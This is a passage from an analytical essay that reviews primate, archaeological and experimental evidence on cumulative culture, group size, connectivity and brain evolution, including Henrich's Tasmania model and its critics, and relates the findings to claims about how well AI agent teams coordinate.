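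The difference between nine and 15 could be due to chance with samples this small. The groups had a clearer advantage in getting started. In the original study, 27 of 35 children in groups reached at least the first stage, compared with 16 of 35 who worked alone. Reindl and colleagues suggest that company may mainly have made children keener to try. The groups also had more time. Their two and a half hours allowed at least half an hour per child on average, even if only one used the box at a time, while the children who worked alone averaged 13 minutes. Comparisons between AI teams and single agents have the same weakness when the team uses more computing.

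Whether the children showed cumulative culture depends on its definition. Some researchers use the term for any process in which a group improves a technique step by step, and the experiment meets that definition because children in groups did better on average. Others, including Boyd and colleagues, require a result that no individual could reach alone, and the nine children rule this out. The experiment is good evidence that young children help each other learn in ways that chimpanzees and capuchins don't, but poor evidence that they need that help.

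The chimpanzees' results also have more than one explanation. Victoria Horner, who studies chimpanzees, told Discover (*Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*) that the animals can imitate and behave generously, and may just need more time to invent something and more demonstrations to pass it on. Habit may matter too, although Dean and colleagues found no sign of it. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, chimpanzees learned a laborious way to get a food token out of a box. A high-ranking female then showed them a quicker way, but only a small minority switched. When the experimenters made the old method much less efficient, most of the chimpanzees that had watched her switched.

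### Learning what nobody in the group had invented

Some researchers doubt that apes copy techniques at all. They suggest that a young chimpanzee watching others crack nuts learns only that nuts and stones are worth attention, then works out the technique itself. On this view, ape traditions cannot go beyond the "zone of latent solutions", the set of things any member of the species could invent.

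van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested this at a sanctuary in Zambia with a kind of vending machine. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball into a hole in the drawer, and push the drawer back in. Two groups with 66 chimpanzees between them had the machine and plenty of balls for three months. They tried hard, and in each group they once broke the lid off and ate the stored peanuts, but none of them worked the drawer. The researchers then trained one female in each group. Over 39 two-hour sessions, 14 of the other chimpanzees learned the skill, all of them after watching it repeatedly. Many others watched just as often and never learned.

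Bumblebees can also learn from trained bees a task that they did not solve on their own. Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, built a box in which a bee had to push aside a blue tab before it could push a red tab to reach sugar water. Pushing the blue tab earned no reward, which makes the sequence very hard to discover. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 or 72 hours in total, and no bee opened one. The researchers then paired 15 untrained bees with trained demonstrators for up to about 13 hours, and five of the untrained bees learned to open the box.

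These experiments show that some animals can learn from others what they could not work out alone. They don't show culture accumulating, because humans supplied the invention in both cases, and an animal population has no trainer who already knows the answer. The bees took about two days to train, and Bridges and colleagues had to put a temporary reward under the blue tab before any bee would push it. The chimpanzee experiment was also limited to 66 animals and three months, so some chimpanzee might have found the solution eventually.

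Evidence from the wild suggests that animal traditions can improve. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* describes bighorn sheep that people moved to areas where hunting had wiped out the earlier herds. The new sheep didn't migrate at first, but over decades they migrated farther and got better at reaching fresh grass high in the mountains. But chimpanzees, the same review reports, have been cracking nuts with stone hammers for more than 4,000 years, while human technology went from bronze tools to computers.

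Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude that cumulative change and accurate copying can't explain human dominance, since other animals have both. They propose that human culture is special because it can keep developing indefinitely, while animal traditions develop for a while and then reach a limit. In ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), Morgan illustrates a possible reason with the example of cooking breakfast for his sons. He has to get out the pots, combine ingredients in the right amounts and order, stir until the mixture is thick enough, and serve it. Each step is a goal with smaller steps inside it. Other animals may be unable to imagine such long sequences, or goals within goals, which would limit what their cultures can contain.

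If this hypothesis about individual minds is right, chimpanzees' culture stalls because of limits on what each chimpanzee can think, and better teaching or larger groups would not advance it much further. For AI, it would mean that an agent's ability to plan long nested tasks limits what any number of agents can build up together. It would also rule out one simple reading of the animal evidence, that apes lacked only learning from others and that human achievements followed once it appeared.

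### Group size, diet and the size of the brain

A longer-running debate concerns why primates have such large brains in the first place. The social brain hypothesis holds that they evolved chiefly to handle life in large groups, where each animal has to keep track of allies, rivals and the relationships among them. Its best-known evidence comes from Robin Dunbar, who in 1992 compared 38 genera of primates. Dunbar used the neocortex ratio, which DeCasien's *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* explains as the size of the neocortex, a region involved in memory, learning and processing information, divided by the size of the rest of the brain. The analysis fits a straight line to the logarithms:

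log *N* = *a* + *b* log *C*

Here *N* is the average group size, *C* is the neocortex ratio, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. If *b* were 3, a genus with twice the neocortex ratio of another would typically live in groups eight times as large. Dunbar found a clear relation between the neocortex ratio and group size, but none between the ratio and the share of fruit in the diet.

Such comparisons have to allow for shared ancestry. Suppose ten related species of monkey all live in large groups and all have a large neocortex. They may have inherited both from one ancestor, in which case they count for little more than a single piece of evidence, much as a thousand copies of a model that make the same mistakes do. The usual correction assumes that traits drift at random along the branches of the family tree. The departures of two species *i* and *j* from the fitted line should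 then resemble each other in proportion to the history they share:

Cov(*e*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ) = σ² *t*ᵢⱼ

where *e* is a species' distance from the line, *t*ᵢⱼ is the time between the root of the tree and the point where the two species separated, and σ² is the rate of drift. The analysis gives less weight to similarities between close relatives than to similarities between distant ones.

Alex DeCasien noticed that earlier studies contradicted each other. One had found the largest brains in monogamous species, another in species where several males and several females live and mate together. In both cases, the researchers took their result as support for the social brain hypothesis, arguing that the mating system with the largest brains was the most socially demanding. DeCasien, Higham and Williams analysed a much larger sample in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017).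 After correcting for body size and ancestry, they found that fruit-eaters have larger brains than leaf-eaters, while group size and mating system explained no further variation in brain size. In the World Economic Forum article *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet* (2017), DeCasien said that foraging, social life and cognition probably evolved together, but that diet matters more.

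Eating fruit might go with having a large brain for two different reasons. Fruit is harder to find than leaves and often has a tough skin, so eating it may take more intelligence. It is also richer in energy, and a large brain needs a lot of energy. Intelligence is a response to a difficult habitat only in the first explanation; in the second, diet limits how large a brain a species can support, whatever it uses the brain for.

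The most thorough reanalysis so far finds a role for both diet and social life. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, object that the usual correction treats adaptation as instantaneous. A species that took up leaf-eating recently should still have much of its ancestors' brain. Their model lets brain size move gradually towards the best value for the species' way of life. Leaving out a term for body size, it has the form

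d*y* = −α(*y* − θ) d*t* + σ d*B*

where *y* is the logarithm of brain size, θ is the best value given diet and social life, α is the speed of adaptation and d*B* is random change. A species covers half the distance to θ in a time of ln 2 / α. In one of their analyses this came to about two-thirds of the age of the primate tree, or nearly 50 million years, though the estimate is very uncertain. Living species would then still reflect how their ancestors lived.

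In a comparison of 128 primate species, the best model of brain size included leaf-eating, mating system and group size. Species with more complex social lives tended to have larger brains, and leaf-eaters tended to have smaller ones. Eating fruit mattered less than earlier studies had suggested, so Grabowski and colleagues suspected that the demands of digesting leaves explained the link with diet. Together, the three factors explained 31% of the variation that remained after accounting for body size. Since body size alone accounts for about 80% of the variation, they explain roughly 6% of the total. "Brains scaled with group size" is therefore a strong description of a real but small effect.

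Other analyses also disagree about what explains brain size. *Why big brains?* found diet to be the most consistent factor in primates, with some support for two measures of social life. Grabowski and colleagues list a 2017 study by Sally Street and colleagues, covering 186 species, that linked brain size to social learning, long life and group size. The subtitle of a 2019 paper, *Whatever you want*, describes inconsistent results in this field as "the rule, not the exception". Studies of other animals also give mixed results. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* reports that more social fish have larger brains than less social members of the same species, but *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* reports that ecology, not social life, explains brain size in octopuses, squid and their relatives.

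Dunbar has since developed a more complicated account in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026). In this account, primates in dangerous habitats can protect themselves from predators by growing larger bodies or living in larger groups. Large groups are hard to hold together, so they select for larger brains, and a diet with more fruit supplies the energy. Dunbar argues that two studies that found no link between brain size and group size tested what limits brain growth rather than what drives it. On this view, diet could predict brain size very well without being the reason for it.

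That is a fair point about what a regression can show, and it makes the fruit result less damaging to the social brain hypothesis. But the new evidence is thin. It comes from 31 pairs of species and uses time spent on the ground as a proxy for predation risk, with data on that time for only 15 of the pairs.

### Did primate intelligence follow group size?

Evans and colleagues begin their history of intelligence explosions with the sentence "Primate intelligence scaled with social group size, not habitat difficulty." Their only source is a 1998 review by Dunbar. The link to group size has some support, since Grabowski and colleagues still find it with better methods and more species. But ruling out habitat difficulty goes well beyond the evidence. DeCasien, Higham and Williams found that diet was the better predictor, and even in Dunbar's latest account, dangerous habitats make primates live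 in large groups.

The sentence also goes from a claim about brains to a claim about intelligence. Brain size is a rough measure of what an animal can do, and direct tests of ability have had mixed results. A 2014 study by Evan MacLean and colleagues compared self-control in many species of mammals and birds. Species with larger brains tended to show more self-control. Among primates, a varied diet predicted self-control, but group size did not. *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* compared macaque species with relaxed and strict social hierarchies, which should make different demands on social skill. The species differed in temperament but were about equally good at understanding what others see and want.

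Averages over all primates are also a poor guide to humans, whose ancestors' brains tripled in size in a few million years, far faster than the usual pace in Grabowski and colleagues' model. In 2018, Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner modelled how much energy a growing human brain uses and how much it helps its owner obtain. The model best reproduced human brain and body size when most of the challenges people faced were ecological, such as finding and preparing food, while fewer involved cooperation and the fewest involved competition between groups. They added that culture may have been important, because ecological challenges favour a large brain only if people can keep gaining skill for many years, and learning from others makes that possible. The model therefore counts against the social brain hypothesis for humans but is compatible with the cultural intelligence hypothesis.

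### Clever individuals and clever groups

Most of this brain research concerns the claim that social life selected for intelligent individuals. The argument about AI depends on a different claim, that groups are more intelligent than their members. Writers on AI often conflate the two because both attribute human intelligence to social life. But millions of years of rivalry and alliance could produce a species whose members are brilliant yet achieve no more together than apart. Conversely, an ant colony can farm fungus even though each ant has a very small brain.

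Orangutans provide some evidence for the claim about individuals. Wild Sumatran orangutans are more sociable than Bornean ones, so they have more chances to learn from each other. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared the two species in zoos, where their living conditions were similar. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems, more cautious and better at holding back hasty responses. Forss and colleagues conclude that selection for learning from others also improved the ability to learn alone. Because the study compared only two species, any other difference in their histories could explain the results.

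If something similar holds for AI, developers who train models alongside other agents will get models that also do better alone. In a related finding, Evans and colleagues report that when developers reward a single model only for correct answers, its reasoning starts to resemble a conversation in which different voices question and correct each other. Even if social reasoning makes such a model good, testing that model alone measures the gain, so the claim about clever individuals gives forecasters no reason to stop relying on single-model scores.

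Evidence that groups are smarter than their individual members directly supports the coordination thesis, but primate research offers less of it. *The origins of human cumulative culture* argues that human foragers divided up their knowledge. People specialised, moved between camps and cooperated with non-relatives, so the population knew far more than any one person. Chimpanzees have nothing comparable. Neither brain measurements nor tests of single apes can confirm this argument, because it is about how a society stores knowledge.

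The puzzle box comes closest to a direct test, because children tried it both in groups and alone. Children typically got further in groups, at least partly because groups led more of them to try and gave them more time, but groups didn't clearly raise the share who finished. Among four groups of chimpanzees, only one animal finished in 120 hours. Being in a group evidently adds little if the members don't teach and copy, which are skills each member must have. But some four-year-olds can solve the box alone in 20 minutes, so a group has little room to outdo its best member. Reindl and colleagues therefore call for experiments with tasks that no child can solve alone.

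## Archaeology: did larger, better connected populations make better tools?

Experiments in which children solve a puzzle box in twenty minutes provide little evidence about techniques that take centuries to develop. Archaeologists can study such techniques directly, because whole populations have gained and lost them. If groups matter more than the ability of their members, people with the same brains should make better tools when there are more of them or when they have more contact with their neighbours. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich modelled this idea mathematically in 2004, and archaeologists have argued about it since.

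### How many people it takes to keep a skill

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, imagines *N* people who differ in some skill, such as making fishing nets. In each generation, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment. The results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for extreme values. The most likely result falls short of the original by α, and β measures how much the results vary.

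The average of a Gumbel distribution lies 0.577β above its peak, so the average learner ends up α − 0.577β below the expert. But the expert was better than the average person of the previous generation, by an expected β ln *N*. This lead grows with *N* because the best of many people is usually further above average than the best of a few. The change in average skill per generation is the expert's lead minus the loss in copying:

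Δ*z̄* = β ln *N* − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill holds steady when this is zero, which gives the smallest population that can keep it:

*N*\* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

If α is six times β, the threshold is about 227 people. In a group of 100, average skill falls by 0.82β per generation until people give up the technique for something simpler. In a group of 1,000, it rises by 1.48β per generation.

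Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the population adds the same 0.69β per generation, whether from 100 to 200 people or from 100,000 to 200,000, so each additional person adds less than the one before. AI forecasters usually model diminishing returns as a power of the number of workers, which eventually outgrows any logarithm. Difficult skills need far more people. Each increase of one in α/β multiplies the threshold by 2.7, so a skill with a ratio of nine needs about 4,550 people.

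Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities, but α and β depend on the learners as well as on the task. If better learners reduced α from six times β to five, the threshold would drop from 227 to 83. Any population would then gain as much as if it had 2.7 times as many people. The model therefore lets us calculate how much population growth would match a given gain in ability, but it doesn't rank population size above ability. Improving ability becomes the better option once a population is so large that nearly tripling it is impractical.

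Variation matters even more. Halving β while α stays the same raises the threshold from 227 to about 91,000, because a population whose members all make the same mistakes rarely produces anyone better than the expert. This is a problem for AI instances that think alike. But a computer can copy a file without loss, so AI systems need no minimum number of instances to preserve a technique once someone has written it down. More instances could still help them find new techniques.

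### What the Tasmanians lost

Henrich built the model to explain Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. According to Henrich, the roughly 4,000 Tasmanians Europeans met in the eighteenth century had the simplest technology of any people known at the time. They had about 24 kinds of tool, and no bone tools, fish hooks, nets, spear-throwers or warm clothing.

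Their ancestors had made at least some of these. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, but fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear about 3,500 years ago, and fish bones slightly earlier. Stone tools meanwhile improved a little. Both trends fit the model, because a shrinking population can become too small to keep difficult skills while staying large enough to keep easy ones. Henrich puts *N* at about 800, counting only adults of one sex who were young enough to learn new techniques. That many people could keep any skill with α/β below 7.3, while ten times as many could keep skills with α/β up to 9.6.

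Critics doubt that the Tasmanians lost much. Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016) say in *The empirical case against the “demographic turn” in Palaeolithic archaeology* that Henrich's claim that mainland Aboriginal people had hundreds more tools comes from a rough estimate that added together the tools of several tribes. They compare systematic counts of the tools that five Aboriginal populations used to get food.

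| Population | Tools | Tool parts |
|---|---|---|
| Arrernte | 16 | 42 |
| Pitapita | 15 | 63 |
| Groote Eylandt | 13 | 32 |
| Tasmanians | 11 | 15 |
| Tiwi | 11 | 14 |

These counts refute the claim about hundreds of tools. Collard and colleagues also see no big difference in the number of parts. That is harder to accept, because the Tasmanians' tools had less than half as many parts as those of the first three groups. The Tiwi don't support their argument either. They lived on two islands 50 kilometres off the coast and had little contact with the mainland, so Henrich counts their simple tools as evidence for his model.

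The critics' best objection is that the Tasmanians stopped making bone points but went on weaving baskets and building bark canoes, which is harder. A population large enough to keep the harder skills should also have kept the easier one. Bone points are the only kind of artefact the Tasmanians certainly stopped making, and they can be made by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Henrich suggests that people had used some of the bone tools to make warm clothing. If tailoring was the skill that disappeared, people may have stopped making the points because they no longer needed them.

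Perhaps nobody needed the clothing either. Some archaeologists think grease and ochre protected the skin better, or that fishing was a waste of effort when seals and shellfish were available. Collard and colleagues point out that the first farmers in Britain ate no seafood even near the coast, although their population was growing fast. Others question whether the Tasmanians ever gave up fishing. Some historical records describe them eating fish, and the old fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals.

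Henrich replies that such explanations have to cover every missing tool, in every season and part of the island. He compares Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, which is colder but has similar winds and vegetation. People there also lived on seals, shellfish and birds, yet they used bows, barbed spears, nets, sewn clothing and many bone tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in touch with groups further north. The comparison suggests that such things are probably useful on a cold coast, but it can't show whether the Tasmanians lacked them because of their numbers, their isolation or something else in their history.

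The Polar Inuit are a clearer case of a population losing useful tools, because they took up kayaks and bows again as soon as visitors brought them. But they lost theirs to a sudden epidemic, not through the slow decline in Henrich's model.

### Population density and modern behaviour

If skills can be lost when a population shrinks, population growth might explain sudden progress. Art and more complex tools became common in western Eurasia about 45,000 years ago, although anatomically modern humans had existed for far longer. Many of the same things had appeared in southern Africa about 90,000 years ago and then vanished for a time. The archaeologist Richard Klein attributed modern behaviour to a genetic change in the brain about 50,000 years ago, but that can't explain why they appeared earlier in Africa or why they vanished.

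Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009), in *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior*, proposed instead that population density explains when modern behaviour appeared. In their model, people live in many small groups with some migration between them. Children first learn from a parent and may then copy someone more skilled. More migration has the same effect as a larger population. Powell and his co-authors used genetic data to estimate when each region became as densely populated as Europe was 45,000 years ago, then checked whether modern behaviour appeared there at about that time. They did not rule out that a biological change also played a part, according to the archaeology news site Stone Pages (2009).

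The dates matched in sub-Saharan Africa, North Africa and the Levant, but not in southern, northern or central Asia. Powell and colleagues also did not find that density in sub-Saharan Africa had fallen below the threshold during the long gap in the record, a gap that a population theory should be especially good at explaining.

A later analysis of whole genomes fits the density theory less well. It suggests that modern behaviour appeared in Africa while populations were shrinking and reached Europe when numbers there were at a historic low. Klein and Teresa Steele used a different measure of population, the size of shellfish in South African sites. People who gather heavily leave shellfish less time to grow, so smaller shells suggest more people. The shells did not shrink until the Later Stone Age, well after the first signs of complex behaviour. These methods all measure population indirectly,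 but they give the density theory little support.

### Islanders, farmers and foragers

Records of recent societies include both tools and population sizes, so researchers can test the link without estimating prehistoric numbers. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared the marine tools of ten island societies at about the time Europeans arrived. Kline and Boyd chose islands because contact between populations is easier to judge there than on a continent. According to the columnist Matt Ridley, they scored each tool by its number of working parts, so a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one and a crab trap with a baited lever counted as 16. Larger populations, such as Hawaii with 275,000 people, had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones. The link held after Kline and Boyd allowed for the risk of food shortages and for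 how thoroughly anthropologists had studied each society.

Ten societies is a small sample, but a study of 40 farming and herding groups found the same pattern. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, population size explained 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in the number of parts. The risk of food shortages explained no further variation.

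Among hunter-gatherers the result was nearly the opposite. Foragers who will starve if a hunt fails have good reason to make specialised tools, which tend to have more parts. An Inuit harpoon, for example, has a detachable head on a line so that a wounded seal can't escape. Collard and colleagues review several studies that tested this explanation against population size. In a worldwide sample of 20 groups, only measures of risk predicted how complex the tools were. Risk also predicted complexity better than population size did among 85 groups in western North America. Among 49 groups in a third sample, population size was linked to some features of the tools, but the link disappeared once the researchers allowed for risk and for how often people moved.

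Two studies looked at change over time. In Texas, the number of types of stone point rose and fell with global temperature, not population, over more than 12,000 years. On the central coast of California, people switched about 900 years ago from nets to hooks and lines, which catch less fish per hour. Brian Codding and Terry Jones concluded that net fishing, which requires people to work together, was no longer worthwhile. The population was falling, so people might instead have forgotten how to fish with nets, but the switch was quick and involved a new kind of hook.

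By the critics' count, two of eight proper tests support the population theory. Both concern food producers, but everyone foraged until about 12,000 years ago. *Tool use as adaptation* notes the same contrast between food producers and foragers, and suggests that the effects of environment and population depend on how people get their food.

Larger farming societies also have more specialists. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) points out that a smith or carpenter can master harder techniques because other people grow the food. Specialisation could therefore explain why larger populations have better tools, even though fewer people learn each craft. Neither favourable study allowed for this. The advantage would still come from the group, but through division of labour rather than having more people to copy.

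### Who learns from whom

Vaesen and colleagues also dispute the models' assumptions. In Henrich's model, learners all copy the best person, whereas several studies of small societies report that people mostly learn from their parents. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (Vaesen 2012) had already found that the population effect depends on Henrich's assumption. In its simulations, larger populations were no more skilled than small ones if everyone copied the most common behaviour. Vaesen and colleagues ran further simulations and found the same when everyone copies only a parent.

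Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that the 2004 paper had covered mixed cases. If learners copy the best person a share *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the change in skill becomes

Δ*z̄* = *p*[−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)]

When *p* is zero, nothing changes, as the critics found. For any *p* above zero, the threshold is the same as before, but skill rises or falls more slowly.

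They also argue that the field studies show children learning from parents first and from better practitioners later. The Aka of central Africa told researchers that they had learned most skills from their parents, but the same study describes boys learning to hunt from great elephant hunters. The Aka had also recently adopted the crossbow, so parents could not have passed it down from earlier generations. The reply is convincing on this point because the critics' result holds only if people ignore experts altogether.

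A second objection is that people who lose their best teachers can practise more, or make do with less. If a village that netted 100 fish a day now nets 90, it may well keep its nets. Henrich and colleagues answer that some losses are all or nothing, since a bow is useless to people who have forgotten how to make the string. They also cite Adrian Bell's study of weavers in Tonga relearning a lost technique. The weavers' skills followed a Gumbel distribution, and Bell's estimates of α and β suggested that skill could well decline if the teachers weren't good enough. In laboratory experiments, larger groups have mostly done better, though *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports the reverse for groups making paper planes.

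The dispute over the data is about what counts as a population. In the model, *N* is the number of people who share knowledge, which may be far larger than a band or village. The study of western North America treated nine Shoshone groups as separate populations, although Shoshone groups intermarried and held rituals together. Other peoples in the sample traded over long distances and used the same shell money. Henrich and colleagues compare treating such groups as separate to counting the kinds of tools in American cities and finding that large cities have no more than small ones.

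The population figures may also be wrong. Most of the forager studies took them from one source. Henrich and colleagues checked the figures for 15 Californian groups against another compilation and found the same number for only one group. For the North Foothills Yokuts, one source gives 360 people and the other 3,900. Errors of this size could easily hide a real effect.

Collard and colleagues had two answers to this kind of criticism. First, researchers obtained most of the farmers' population figures in the same way, yet those figures did show an effect. Second, foragers have more complex tools in poorer environments, where populations are normally smaller, so better figures should not reverse the result. Henrich and colleagues dispute the first answer. They say the farming study used much larger groups with their own languages and territories, many of them on islands, and so came closer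 to measuring who shared knowledge with whom.

Their criticism explains why the forager studies might have missed an effect of population, but it doesn't explain away the effect of risk. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because supporters can blame any negative result on unmeasured contact. A fair test must therefore measure contact independently of the tools.

A later modelling study, *Revisiting the Effect of Population Size on Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, finds that population size hardly changes the level of skill a society eventually reaches under a wide range of conditions. Copying errors and the size of each learner's network usually matter more. A larger population produces inventions faster and so reaches its final skill level sooner, but this makes much difference only when inventions are very rare.

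### How inventions travel between camps

Hunter-gatherers usually live in small camps, so most of the people they could learn from live elsewhere. Henrich and colleagues cite research on the Hadza of Tanzania and the Aché of Paraguay, who learn about toolmaking and other skills from networks that reach well beyond their own bands. Some inventions have spread a long way. On Borneo, Penan hunters attract pigs and deer by imitating macaque calls. The best of these hunters learned the technique from Kenyah villagers, who had learned it from hunters in another area.

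Contact between groups can also lead people to combine inventions. In Siberia, the Khanty found that snowmobiles put too much strain on their traditional sledges. One man made a stronger sledge by borrowing features from Russian horse-drawn ones, and other communities then copied his design. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity* lists such combinations as a separate reason why connected groups might have more tools, in addition to having more inventors and a lower risk of forgetting inventions.

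*What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) argues that a larger population generally helps, but more connection helps only up to a point. When everyone is in touch with everyone else, the first decent solution spreads quickly and people stop working on alternatives that might have become better. The paper's example is the electric car, which made up over a third of American car production in 1900 and largely disappeared after the Model T arrived in 1908.

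Hunter-gatherer camps may be close to the right balance between connection and separation. Andrea Migliano and colleagues, whose study Henrich and Muthukrishna cite, mapped contacts among the Agta of the Philippines and simulated how inventions would build up over these networks. Progress was faster than in a network that linked everyone directly, because separate clusters of families could develop different ideas before combining them. The inventions were simulated, so the study shows only what such a network could do. For AI, it suggests that giving every agent immediate access to every result may not be the best way to organise a long search.

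### When did people start to need each other's inventions?

All of this concerns people who already depended on accumulated knowledge. In 2024, Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault used stone tools to estimate when that dependence began. They counted the steps needed to make tools from the last 3.3 million years and compared the counts with what apes and untrained people can manage. They concluded that during the Middle Pleistocene, about 770,000 to 130,000 years ago, toolmaking went beyond what one person could reinvent alone.

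Henrich and Muthukrishna describe the growth of the human brain over about two million years as an adaptation for learning from others. If Paige and Perreault are right, more than a million years of that growth came before any stone tool that required cumulative culture. Learning from others may still have favoured larger brains during that time, by helping the young pick up things they could eventually have worked out alone. Early humans may also have had complicated ways of working wood or preparing plants, which rarely leave traces. Paige and Perreault's date is therefore the latest likely start for cumulative culture, which could have begun much earlier.

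The order of events fits a feedback loop in which brains began improving first. In Henrich's model, each improvement in learning lowers α and with it the number of people needed to keep a skill. Eventually that number falls below the size of existing populations, and skills that used to die out begin to accumulate, even if no group has grown. But population growth would leave behind the same stone tools.

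### Numbers, contact, climate and ability

The causes archaeologists want to compare tend to change together. Rising seas ended Tasmania's contact with the mainland and halved its land while the climate was also changing. A harsher climate can make complicated tools more useful but leave fewer people to learn from. Better tools also feed more people, so a region with many inhabitants and elaborate equipment may have got the equipment first.

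Ability is the hardest factor to isolate. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours, and Henrich suggests that smaller or less sociable groups could account for differences in their technology. But fossils preserve the size of a brain much better than its wiring, so nobody can check whether Neanderthals learned as well as we do. This matters because a slightly higher α would have the same effect as a much smaller population.

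We can sometimes separate these causes in recent history, though not in prehistory. When the Polar Inuit regained the kayak, they had the same brains as before and lived in the same place, but they had met migrants who knew how to build one. This is strong evidence that isolation can keep a group from recovering techniques it badly needs. However, that single group of migrants was enough to restore the kayak before the population had grown.

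## Experiments with human groups: the members' ability or the way they work together?

Unlike archaeologists, experimenters can assign volunteers to groups at random, which makes ability roughly equal across groups. They can also vary the size of the groups or the contact between members. Other researchers have let ability vary and measured how well it predicts what a group achieves.

### More people, more teachers

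Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes a 2013 experiment in which Maxime Derex and colleagues put 366 male students in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The students watched a demonstration of how to make a simple virtual arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. They then made tools over many rounds and could look at what others in their group had made. Larger groups were less likely to lose a tool and more likely to improve it.

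Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse for their size. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, answered with a calculation. Suppose each person independently has an 80% chance of making only arrowheads by the last round. The chance that nobody in a group of *n* makes nets is then 0.8ⁿ, which is 64% for a pair and 3% for a group of sixteen.

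| People per group | Groups | Groups with no nets at the end | Expected if members act independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 8 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 12 | 1 | 0.3 |

The fit is close, although Derex had to estimate the 80% from people in groups, since nobody played alone. This counters the criticism that large groups did worse, but it also means they kept the net about as often as the same number of independent people would have. Derex accepts this and replies that the population models work the same way. In terms of coordination capacity, the gain on this measure was about zero.

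Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) varied the number of teachers in chains of learners. According to *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, each new generation consisted of either one learner with one teacher or five learners with five teachers. Over ten generations, learners with five teachers got better at using an image editor, while those with one did not. In a second experiment, the first generation were trained experts at tying knots, and the skill declined faster in the chains with one teacher. Kempe and Mesoudi also found an advantage for larger groups in an experiment with jigsaw puzzles (*An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*).

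An experiment with paper planes gave a different result. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, 543 students built planes either alone or after studying one, two or four planes from the previous generation. Flights got 1.21 metres longer over eight generations when students had one plane to study, and 1.38 metres longer when one person built eight planes alone. With two or four planes to study, flights did not reliably improve, even though the best of four planes naturally flew farther than a single one.

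The difference probably arose because Muthukrishna's learners could ignore bad examples more easily. They knew each teacher's score and mostly copied the best one. The plane builders had to spend equal time looking at each plane. They still copied good planes more closely than bad ones, but the more planes they saw, the less accurately they copied any of them, perhaps because they couldn't remember so many designs. More teachers seem to help only when learners can easily find the best one.

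### Two routes to a remedy

Easy copying also has a drawback. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) had students develop a remedy for a virtual virus by combining ingredients three at a time. Two of the 56 possible combinations unlocked a new ingredient, and each started a separate path of discoveries. To get past the third discovery on either path, students had to combine it with the third discovery on the other.

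In twelve fully connected groups of six, everyone saw everyone else's results after each of 72 attempts. Another twelve groups were partly connected. They started as three isolated pairs, and after 36 attempts, members began to take turns visiting another pair for three attempts at a time. Six of the fully connected groups reached the third discovery on the first path and four reached it on the second, but none reached both. Seven of the partly connected groups reached both discoveries, and all seven combined them.

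The fully connected groups did better at first. When someone found a useful ingredient, others adopted it within two attempts almost 70% of the time. But this soon put everyone on the same path, and starting on the other path would have meant accepting lower scores for a while. On average, these groups made their best remedy by attempt 35.

Isolation didn't always help. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs had taken the same path, so they had nothing to combine. In the other two, the pairs were on different paths but met too early, before either path was finished, and those that were behind abandoned their own path and copied the leaders.

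Derex and Boyd built the game to reward combining two paths, and players couldn't lose what they had discovered, as small isolated populations can. In an earlier experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, better connected groups did better on a difficult search. Their players were looking for the best spot on a map and could jump anywhere in one move, so a group stuck in a poor place could easily leave it. Separation is worthwhile when a better solution takes many steps to reach and the first steps look worse than what the group already has.

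Some evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that variety is valuable. Henrich and Muthukrishna cite a study of American patents from 1880 to 1940, which used surnames as a sign of cultural background. People with the same surname filed more patents if they lived in counties with a wider mix of surnames. This could be because inventive people moved to such counties, but the researchers also looked at immigration that depended on accidents, such as famines and the routes of new railways.

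### One person with a group's worth of time

In *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015), people competed with simple learning programs. Human reasoning contributed a good deal to invention, but groups produced more complex objects than any isolated person could in the same time. As with the puzzle box, however, the groups had more total working time.

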